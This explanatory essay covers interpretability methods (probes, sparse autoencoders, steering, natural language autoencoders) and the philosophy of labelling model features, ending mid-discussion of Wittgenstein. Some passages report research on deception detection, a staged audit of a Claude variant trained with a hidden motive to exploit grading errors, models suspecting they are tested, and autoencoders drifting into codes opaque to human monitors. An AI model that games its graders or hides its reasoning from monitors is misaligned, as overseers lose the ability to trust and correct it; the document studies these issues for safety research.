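# Mapping a model's internal features onto human concepts, and what such mappings presuppose

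## What a feature, a concept and a label are

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a long chain of arithmetic with billions of settings. Training determines those settings, and no engineer decides what each step is for. Interpretability researchers look for recurring patterns in the arithmetic and give them names such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "sadness" or "error in code". Each name applies human language to a pattern that came from training, so it rests on some assumption about what people and the model have in common.

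### Activations and directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, number by number. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the state after any layer as the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If a token starts as (1, 0), the first layer adds (0, 2) and the second adds (1, −1), then the residual stream is (1, 2) after the first layer and (2, 1) after the second.

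An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of input. Activations often contain thousands of numbers, but an activation of just two can be drawn on a sheet of paper as a point, or as an arrow from the centre of the sheet to that point. A direction can be written as an arrow of length one, which is also a list of two numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives how far the activation's arrow reaches in that direction.

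A feature is a pattern in a model's activations, usually a direction, that researchers treat as one unit of representation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours as an illustration. Red is the direction (1, 0) and blue is the direction (0, 1). A purple with equal parts of both is (1, 1), which gives a reading of 1 along red and 1 along blue. A bluer purple, (0.2, 0.9), gives readings of 0.2 and 0.9. The reading along each direction shows how much of that colour is present. A feature "fires" on an input when the reading along it is high.

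The "linear representation hypothesis" is the assumption that models encode information as directions. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds only in some settings, because researchers have also found information in structures that no single direction captures.

### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

In some parts of a network, each number in the list is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Interpretability would be much easier if every neuron stood for one thing. Early work on image models found a few that came close, such as curve detectors, but many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of cats and on pictures of cars.

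The colours show how this can happen. If red takes one axis of the sheet and blue takes the other, no axis is left for green. But all three colours fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart around the centre: red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The first number now rises with red and falls with green or blue, and the second rises with green and falls with blue. Each colour still has its own direction, but neither number stands for a single colour.

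Reading back pure green gives 1 along the green direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A standard network component, the ReLU, then sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves only green. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show that this recovery is exact whenever only one of the three colours is present. It fails when all three are present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare a dark red, with only red, at 1/3, and a salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3. Both land on the point (1/3, 0), so no later step can distinguish them.

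A model can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works as long as features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs. Much of what people write about is sparse in this way. For example, few sentences mention dogs, and fewer still mention both dogs and the Golden Gate Bridge. High dimensions also help. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, an active feature also slightly shifts the readings along the directions that overlap with its own, which is called interference.

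In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect on purpose by training very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

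Whether large language models do the same is less certain, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, two features at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes make both neurons respond to both features without any crowding. On either explanation, the feature to be named is a direction. Unlike neurons, directions are not explicit parts of the network, so researchers have to find one before they can name it.

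### Vehicle and content

Suppose researchers have found a feature in a model that handles both text and images. It fires on photographs of spaniels and terriers, on a sentence about taking a puppy to the vet, and on the German word *Hund*. They label it "dog". Later, a colleague runs wildlife photographs through the model, and the feature fires on some of the wolf photographs.

The case is invented, but its parts come from published research. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One feature fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, and more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*,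 Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a feature in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 that had the automatic label "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". When they suppressed the feature while the model wrote about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature had more to do with the letters *coff* than with the drink.

Explaining what the wolves show about the dog feature requires a distinction that philosophers of mind draw between a representation's vehicle and its content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) urge the field to adopt this distinction. The vehicle is the internal pattern that does the representing, here a direction in the model's activations. The content is what that pattern represents, which may be dogs or something else. The wildlife photographs don't change the vehicle, but they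 cast doubt on what researchers said about its content.

The interpretability literature often uses "feature" both for something inside a model and for a property of the input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the philosophy of interpretability, finds both uses in two of the field's founding texts. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that neural networks "consist of" features connected by weights, which puts features inside the model. But they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of the dog. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for a direction in the model's activation space.

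Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, would include arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second, any property that people can understand, would exclude chemical structures that nobody understands yet, though a model that predicts how proteins fold could well rely on one. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

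Usage has not settled since. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, while *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists what a feature is among the field's most significant open questions.

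This ambiguity matters because "The model has a dog feature" can report either a measurement, that a certain direction exists and fires on certain inputs, or an interpretation, that the model represents dogs. A reader who takes it as both accepts the interpretation without evidence for it. The remedy is to use "feature" only for the vehicle (here, the direction) and to treat its content as still to be established. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) do roughly this in *Position*. They define a feature as a region of activation space (strictly, a subspace) and treat whether it means anything as a separate question that needs further evidence.

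### What a label adds

"Concept" is nearly as ambiguous as "feature". Barez and colleagues use it for any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Bereska and Gavves use it for categories that group things by shared properties. Both definitions require less than the one most philosophers have in mind, in which a concept is a way of grouping cases that guides inference and action and that one can apply correctly or incorrectly.

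A person who has the concept of a dog groups terriers with Great Danes and leaves out foxes. If she hears that there is a dog next door, she concludes that it was once a puppy and that it may bark at night. She can also misapply the concept. If she takes a wolf at dusk for a dog, she has made a mistake, even if a reasonable one. The set of cases to which a concept applies is its extension. The extension of "dog", in the everyday use of the word, contains every dog, including those she will never meet, and no wolves.

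The list of inputs on which a feature has fired is a record, and nothing in it counts as a mistake until researchers label the feature. If they label it "dog", firing on a wolf is an error, and so is failing to fire on a pug. If they label it "dog-like animal", firing on the wolf is correct. Both labels fit the record equally well until someone tests the feature on wolves.

There are other possible explanations for the dog feature's weak firing on wolves. Templeton and colleagues list several for weak firings of their own features. The strength of a firing may reflect how confident the model is, or how central an example is to the category. The sparse autoencoder may have separated two features badly. A neighbouring "wolf" direction may overlap with the dog direction and raise its reading through interference. Or the description of the feature may be slightly inaccurate.

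Their work also shows how a label can be revised. One feature fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python program, which suggested the label "typo". It fired on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, but not in ordinary English prose. It also fired on an attempt to divide by zero, where nothing is misspelt. The team settled on "errors in code", but added that it had not shown that the feature covers all such errors. Each test was useful because it used a new case that some candidate labels covered and others did not.

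Anyone who labels a feature therefore claims more than a correlation, as Joshi and colleagues explain. If a description predicts when a feature will fire on fresh text, this is evidence that the description separates contexts where the feature fires from contexts where it doesn't. Using the description as a label also means claiming that the feature corresponds to the concept described. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Activations at some layer may predict very well whether the model will refuse. This shows that one can read refusal off the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there, because something else in an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusal.

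For the label "dog" to be right, it may be enough that the model and the people who use the word group the same cases together. They may also have to draw the same inferences, find the same things similar, or respond to correction in the same way.

The other question is which evidence decides whether a label is right. Mechanistic evidence comes from measuring or changing a model's internal states. Behavioural evidence comes from what the model says and does across varied situations, including its written reasoning. The two can support different conclusions. Suppose the dog feature fires on a photograph of a wolf, but the model, when asked what the photograph shows, answers "a wolf" and correctly explains how wolves differ from dogs. We then have to decide whether the answer refutes the label, or whether the label captures something about the model that the answer leaves out.

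An inaccurate label matters little when the feature is about dogs, but researchers also hope to use labels to judge whether a model is safe, by looking for internal signs of deception that don't show in its output. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading too much into them, since a model can represent lying without lying itself. Williams and colleagues add that deception, on the standard philosophical account, requires an intention to cause a false belief, which jokes, fiction and honest errors lack. If a feature labelled "deception" fires on every false statement, it will raise false alarms over novels. If it fires only on talk about lying, it may not fire when a model misleads its user with carefully chosen truths, and a developer who trusts the label may release that model.

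## How interpretability methods attach human labels to internal features

To attach a label such as "deception" to a feature, researchers can start from the concept and search the model for it, or start from the feature and look for a concept that fits. More recently, they have also trained language models to describe a whole activation in ordinary English. Each approach relies on human judgement at a different point, and mistakes enter at different points too.

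### Starting from a concept

The simplest way to start from concepts is to check each part of a network against a list of them. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image-recognition networks. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to particular pixels, so they mark which part of a photograph is the dog and which is the grass.

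The team ran every picture through a network and recorded where each unit, or neuron, fired. They counted a unit as firing only on the top 0.5% of its readings across the whole collection. Then they compared the pixels where the unit fired with the pixels that carried each label, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels where the unit fires and the concept is present) ÷ (pixels where at least one of the two is true)

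The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Bau and colleagues called a unit a "detector" for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04. If several concepts exceeded this threshold, they labeled the unit with the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the pictures contain 10,000 pixels and dogs cover 300 of them. A unit fires on 50 pixels, the top 0.5%, and 14 of those show dogs. The number of pixels that show a dog, make the unit fire, or both is 50 + 300 − 14 = 336, so the overlap score is 14 ÷ 336, or about 0.042. That is high enough for the unit to be labeled a dog detector, although 36 of the 50 pixels on which it fires show something else.

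The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) objects in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the firing of units with concept labels often correlates only weakly with those concepts. Part of this weakness is arithmetical, because a unit that may fire on only 50 pixels cannot cover 300 dog pixels and would score just 0.17 even if it fired only on dogs. Chance would put only one or two dog pixels among the 50, so 14 dog pixels is a real association, though a much weaker one than the word "detector" suggests.

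Bau and colleagues also asked raters to look at the image patches on which a unit fired most strongly and decide whether its label described most of them. In the last of the layers tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the method can only choose labels from Broden, which has few words for the simple patterns that early layers respond to. Even when both kinds of label fit, they can differ. For example, the program labeled one unit "crosswalk", while a person labeled it "horizontal lines".

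However, the network's own units lined up with human concepts much better than random directions did, so the match was not an accident of the method. When the team randomly rotated a layer's axes, which leaves the network's abilities unchanged, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, dropped both the fixed list and the restriction to single units. A user defines a concept by collecting examples, which for "striped" might be 30 photographs from a search engine, along with random photographs for contrast. The method then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations that the two sets produce at one layer. The "concept activation vector" is the direction in activation space perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

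The next step is to test whether the direction matters to the network's output. For a photograph of a zebra, Kim and colleagues calculate how fast the network's score for "zebra" rises as the activation moves a tiny step in the striped direction:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here *a* is the activation, *v* is the concept activation vector, and ∇h(a) measures how the zebra score *h* changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the concept's score for the zebra class is 0.8.

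Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This removes vectors with no stable effect, but a stable vector may still represent something other than the concept the user had in mind, because the classifier uses whatever sets the user's photographs apart from the random ones. When the team ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because chief executives wear suits.

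Both methods date from a time when much of this research concerned image classifiers. The concept-first method now in regular use on language models is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether a concept is present. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. According to Barez and colleagues, work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information that can be read from a model's activations.

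Human judgement enters a probe through the labelled examples used to train it. Researchers building a probe for deception might collect honest and deceptive statements and label each one. If every deceptive statement in the set is also false, the probe may learn to recognise falsehood instead, and testing it on similar examples will not show which of the two it detects.

### Did the probe learn the concept by itself?

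Even with perfect examples, high accuracy has two possible explanations. The model's activations may already separate the cases, or the probe may have learned to do so during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. English grammar is no help with this control task, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

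selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, the flexible one could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

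The check can also change conclusions about the model. Probes on ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which may account for the extra accuracy.

The same observation supports an objection to control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another experiment in the paper had pointed the other way. Each random tag depends only on the word, and activations carry information about which word the model is processing, so they can help predict the tag. The measure assumes they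 cannot, because the tags are random. A high control score can therefore partly reflect the model, and selectivity is better used to compare probes on the same activations than as an absolute measure.

Researchers still use control tasks, which they design to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so a probe can't beat it using position alone. All 50 probes on the layers reported in the main text beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, their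 average margin was about 0.28 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' scores, but researchers would have to identify any other shortcuts and design separate controls for them.

### Testing a label by steering

A selective probe shows that information is present at some point in the model, but the model may never use it. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part has to be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part has to change how the concept affects the network's predictions.

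Steering is a common way to test the second condition. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations while it runs and see how the output changes:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe, a dictionary of features, or the difference between the model's activations on two matched prompts. If adding a direction labelled "French" makes the model switch to French, that is evidence for the label. Too large an α can make the output incoherent.

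A related test swaps one feature for another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

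Šekrst and Geld value this test because it does not depend on the label. If the feature had stood for something else, the answer would probably not have moved to the capital of California. They caution that the features belonged to a replacement network that researchers had trained to imitate Claude, although the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself. The work also took a great deal of human effort for a single prompt, which is one reason researchers look for less laborious ways to label millions of features.

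### Starting from a feature

A search that starts from a concept finds only what someone thought to look for. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can search for features without choosing concepts first, and by mid-2024 they were applying SAEs to models with billions of parameters.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, one for each direction in its dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results to rebuild the activation. In the standard version, training minimises this loss:

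loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here *x* is the original activation, *x̂* is the rebuilt one, and the first term is the squared distance between them. The *f*s are the numbers from the encoder, which are never negative. The second term penalizes using many directions at once, and researchers choose λ to set the strength of the penalty. Other versions instead allow a fixed number of directions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, rebuilt the activations of image models from 38 directions at a time, chosen from dictionaries of several thousand.

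Šekrst and Geld point out that nothing in the loss concerns meaning. The loss would be just as low if no one could interpret any of the directions. In the colour example from the previous section, an equal mix of red and blue is the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with red and blue directions rebuilds it with the numbers 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a purple direction, (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds it with the single number 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both are accurate, but purple has the lower penalty. Whether the SAE ends up with "purple" or with "red" and "blue" depends on how often the colours occur together and how many directions the dictionary can hold. Researchers choose the text and the size of the dictionary, so they influence which features exist before anyone names them. Chance also plays a part, and Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among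 the method's known problems.

The directions have no labels after training. A dictionary for a single layer of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, can hold 24,576 of them, so language models now write most labels. OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which a feature fires most strongly. They show the top 5, 10 or 20 to an "explainer" model, marking where the feature fired. The explainer writes a short description, and an "evaluator" model helps score it.

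In this procedure, people now write instructions for the explainer instead of writing the labels themselves. In one common prompt, the explainer has to complete a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find", which presupposes that the neuron does one main thing.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose the dog feature from the previous section fires on 2,000 passages. If the top 20, or 1%, all mention dogs, the explainer will write "dogs", even if many of the other 1,980 are about wolves, hot dogs or dogma.

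In their survey of these methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) add that a feature may represent different things at different strengths. If so, the top examples show only what the feature represents at full strength. The choice of text also matters, because an explainer cannot name a pattern the text doesn't contain.

People are also easily satisfied by strong examples. In an older test of image models, participants saw pictures that strongly activated a unit and pictures that barely activated it, then picked which of two new pictures would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated the test but replaced the strong examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which carry little or no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling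 out the wrong answer. Some of the earlier success at this task therefore did not require understanding the unit.

Colin and colleagues then asked people to describe SAE features in their own words and rate their confidence. Among six image models, participants were most confident about the features of Meta's DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5. But their descriptions of those features agreed with one another less than for any other model and fitted the pictures second worst, so people's confidence in an interpretation is weak evidence that it is right.

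### Scoring a label on new text

For these reasons, researchers score a label by how well it predicts the feature's activations on text the explainer has not seen. In OpenAI's original version, another language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each token of a new passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, though polysemantic neurons are harder to describe than SAE features.

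Simpler scores have since become common. In one, called detection, the evaluator reads a mixture of passages and decides which ones fit the label. If it accepts 18 of 20 passages on which the feature fires and wrongly accepts 4 of 20 random ones, it classifies 90% of the first group and 80% of the second correctly. The score is the average, 85%.

Boggust and colleagues point out that a label can score well on detection even if it is slightly too broad. If a feature fires on passages about dogs, the label "animals" covers all of those passages and few random ones. A score called clarity catches this error. A language model writes new passages from the label, and researchers check whether the feature fires on them more than on random text. Passages written from "animals" will include some about cats and horses, which don't activate the dog feature. But clarity can miss a label that is too narrow.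 "Terriers" would score well because the feature fires on passages about terriers, even though it also fires on passages about other dogs. A researcher who reports only one of these scores can therefore miss one of the two errors.

A label can do well on both and still name something that only correlates with what the feature represents. Šekrst and Geld note that OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this about their own method. Steering partly addresses this problem. To compute a score called faithfulness, researchers have the model continue a random text twice, first with the feature strengthened and then with it switched off. The evaluator judges whether the label fits the first kind of continuation better than the second. Feldhus and Kopf want many more tests of this kind, because most automated scores still measure only correlation.

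Some of the trouble is that English labels are ambiguous. The label "color" could mean that a feature fires on that exact word, on all its forms ("colors", "coloring"), or on words for particular colors, such as "red". Boggust and colleagues developed a small formal language that requires the explainer to choose one of these meanings. They tested it on 100 features per layer in three sets of SAE features. Its descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones and much shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for one standard method. For one feature, the free-text label described a "numeric reference frequently associated with events", while the formal one gave only the number 54.

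SAEs with automatic labels remain in use, but they have not replaced probes. Feldhus and Kopf cite results from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than linear probes. A probe is usually the simpler choice when researchers can specify a concept and collect examples of it, while an SAE is more useful when they don't yet know what to look for.

### Letting a model write the description

Both kinds of dictionary, the list of concepts and the SAE's list of directions, limit what a label can express. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses no dictionary. It translates an activation into English and then back into numbers.

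It consists of two language models with the same design as the model under study. The "verbalizer" receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one place in the prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go, researchers insert the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text. The "reconstructor" sees only this text and has to produce the original activation. It contains just the layers up to the one from which the activation came. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

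loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbalizer's text, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's reconstruction of *h* from that text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it generates descriptions and receives a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

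variance explained = 1 − (loss ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives an error of 0.3, the NLA explains 0.7 of the variance.

The verbalizer initially produced nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text, about 500,000 according to the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, and write what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The team then trained both halves of the NLA on pairs of these summaries and the matching activations. After this "warm start", the NLAs typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

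The prompt for the summaries introduces human judgement by suggesting what to write about, including grammar, genre, style and the words likely to come next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that it "deliberately leads the witness" and brings unknown biases into the descriptions. The NLA therefore first learns to describe activations from Claude's guesses, guided by those suggestions, about what a language model would be tracking.

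### The rabbit and the white jacket

To test whether the descriptions are related to what the model does, the team edited one. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the model starts that line, already mentions a rabbit.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two results to steer the model at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. When the researchers instead replaced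 the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme.

A second experiment addresses the possibility that a vector made from text about mice simply makes the word "mouse" more likely. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The team edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, and steered with the difference between the original and edited vectors. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, although the edit never told it to answer with an odd number.

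Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that something at that point in the model affects the choice, but calling it a belief rather than a record of the instructions needs further evidence.

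The descriptions also contain invented details. In the couplet experiment, the NLA's description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses this example to show that the method can hallucinate. An NLA's description of a passage about Korean history included a specific historical source that the passage never mentioned.

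NLA descriptions are more often right about the general theme than about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore read NLA output for its themes and check important findings by other means. In one case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 identified some users who wrote in English as Russian speakers. The team searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language. Errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the input, because there is no text to compare them with.

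More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat as training went on. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased under the standard recipe, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behavior. Chen limited the increase by training the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims but found that long training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks.

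### What keeps the text in ordinary English

The loss that trains an NLA does not require "rabbit" in its output to mean rabbits, though readers take it that way because the output looks like English. Any code the reconstructor could decode would satisfy the loss. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can show that the verbalizer's words mean what a human reader thinks they mean. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "mouse" and "rabbit" wherever it would have used them, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing. The reconstructions and their scores stay the same, but an English reader now gets the wrong animal. Denamganaï draws on the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a signal's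 meaning is the convention that its sender and receiver settle on. Here the sender is the verbalizer and the receiver is the reconstructor, and the human reader plays no part in their training.

Denamganaï cites an experiment that supports the worry. Researchers started an NLA from implausible claims, and it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard NLA, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

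The words an NLA produces keep their usual meanings for reasons other than the reconstruction loss. Both halves of the NLA start as language models, which learned English from text that people wrote. The warm start gives them ordinary English sentences to imitate. During reinforcement learning, a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to what they were after the warm start.

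So far this seems to have been enough to prevent a secret code, at least in Anthropic's NLAs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse, whereas a code that depended on exact wording would have broken. Denamganaï tested publicly released NLAs for two smaller models and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

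A description in ordinary English can still be false or too vague to be useful. Denamganaï gave a language model the NLA's description of an activation and asked it to pick the true account of a conversation from several close but false ones. On a scale where 0% is no better than reading a description of something else and 100% is perfect, the model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When given the conversation itself instead, it scored between 92% and 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. A text can identify an activation without explaining it, a distinction Šekrst and Geld also draw in their title.

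Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which could not be determined from the conversation. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint, so specifying the concept in advance helped in this case.

Anthropic staged an audit of a version of Claude that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which was to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers. An AI auditor using an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. SAEs found features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

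The amount of computation required also affects which method researchers choose. A probe needs only a little arithmetic. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical for monitoring every step of a long conversation. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to look for suspicions of being tested that the models did not state in their output, and checked the results with other methods.

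The table sets out what researchers take for granted about a concept before they look inside the model.

| Method | Where the concept comes from | What researchers assume before they start |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (2017, now mainly of historical interest) | A fixed list of labelled images | The concept is on the list, its labels mark the right pixels, and a single unit may match it |
| Concept activation vectors (2017) | Examples that the user collects | The examples share the intended concept and little else, and the concept corresponds to a direction |
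| Linear probes with control tasks (in use) | Examples that researchers label | The labels are right, the concept is readable along a direction, and the controls cover the likely shortcuts |
| SAEs with automatic labels (in use) | A description written after training | No particular concept, but each activation is a sum of a few directions, and a short phrase can describe each direction |
| Natural language autoencoders (in use since 2026) | Text from the verbalizer | No particular concept, but English can express what the activation encodes, and the words keep their usual meaning |

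## The view that a label presupposes shared reactions and shared similarities

Every method for labelling features requires a person or a model to decide what a limited set of examples have in common. A researcher does this when choosing photographs of stripes, and an explainer model does it when it reads twenty passages and writes "dogs". Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that the examples alone never settle this decision. In their view, people reach the same answer because they share untaught reactions: they notice the same things, find the same things alike and accept the same corrections. If these philosophers are right, anyone who gives a feature a human label assumes that the model resembles people in some of these respects.

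They wrote about pupils, small children, dogs and calculating machines. None discussed features in neural networks, so extending their conclusions to features is an inference that needs separate justification.

### The pupil who goes on differently

The best-known version of the argument is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In remark 185, a teacher has taught a pupil to write out number series on command. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he has passed tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

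The teacher objects, but the pupil says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he got all of those right. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

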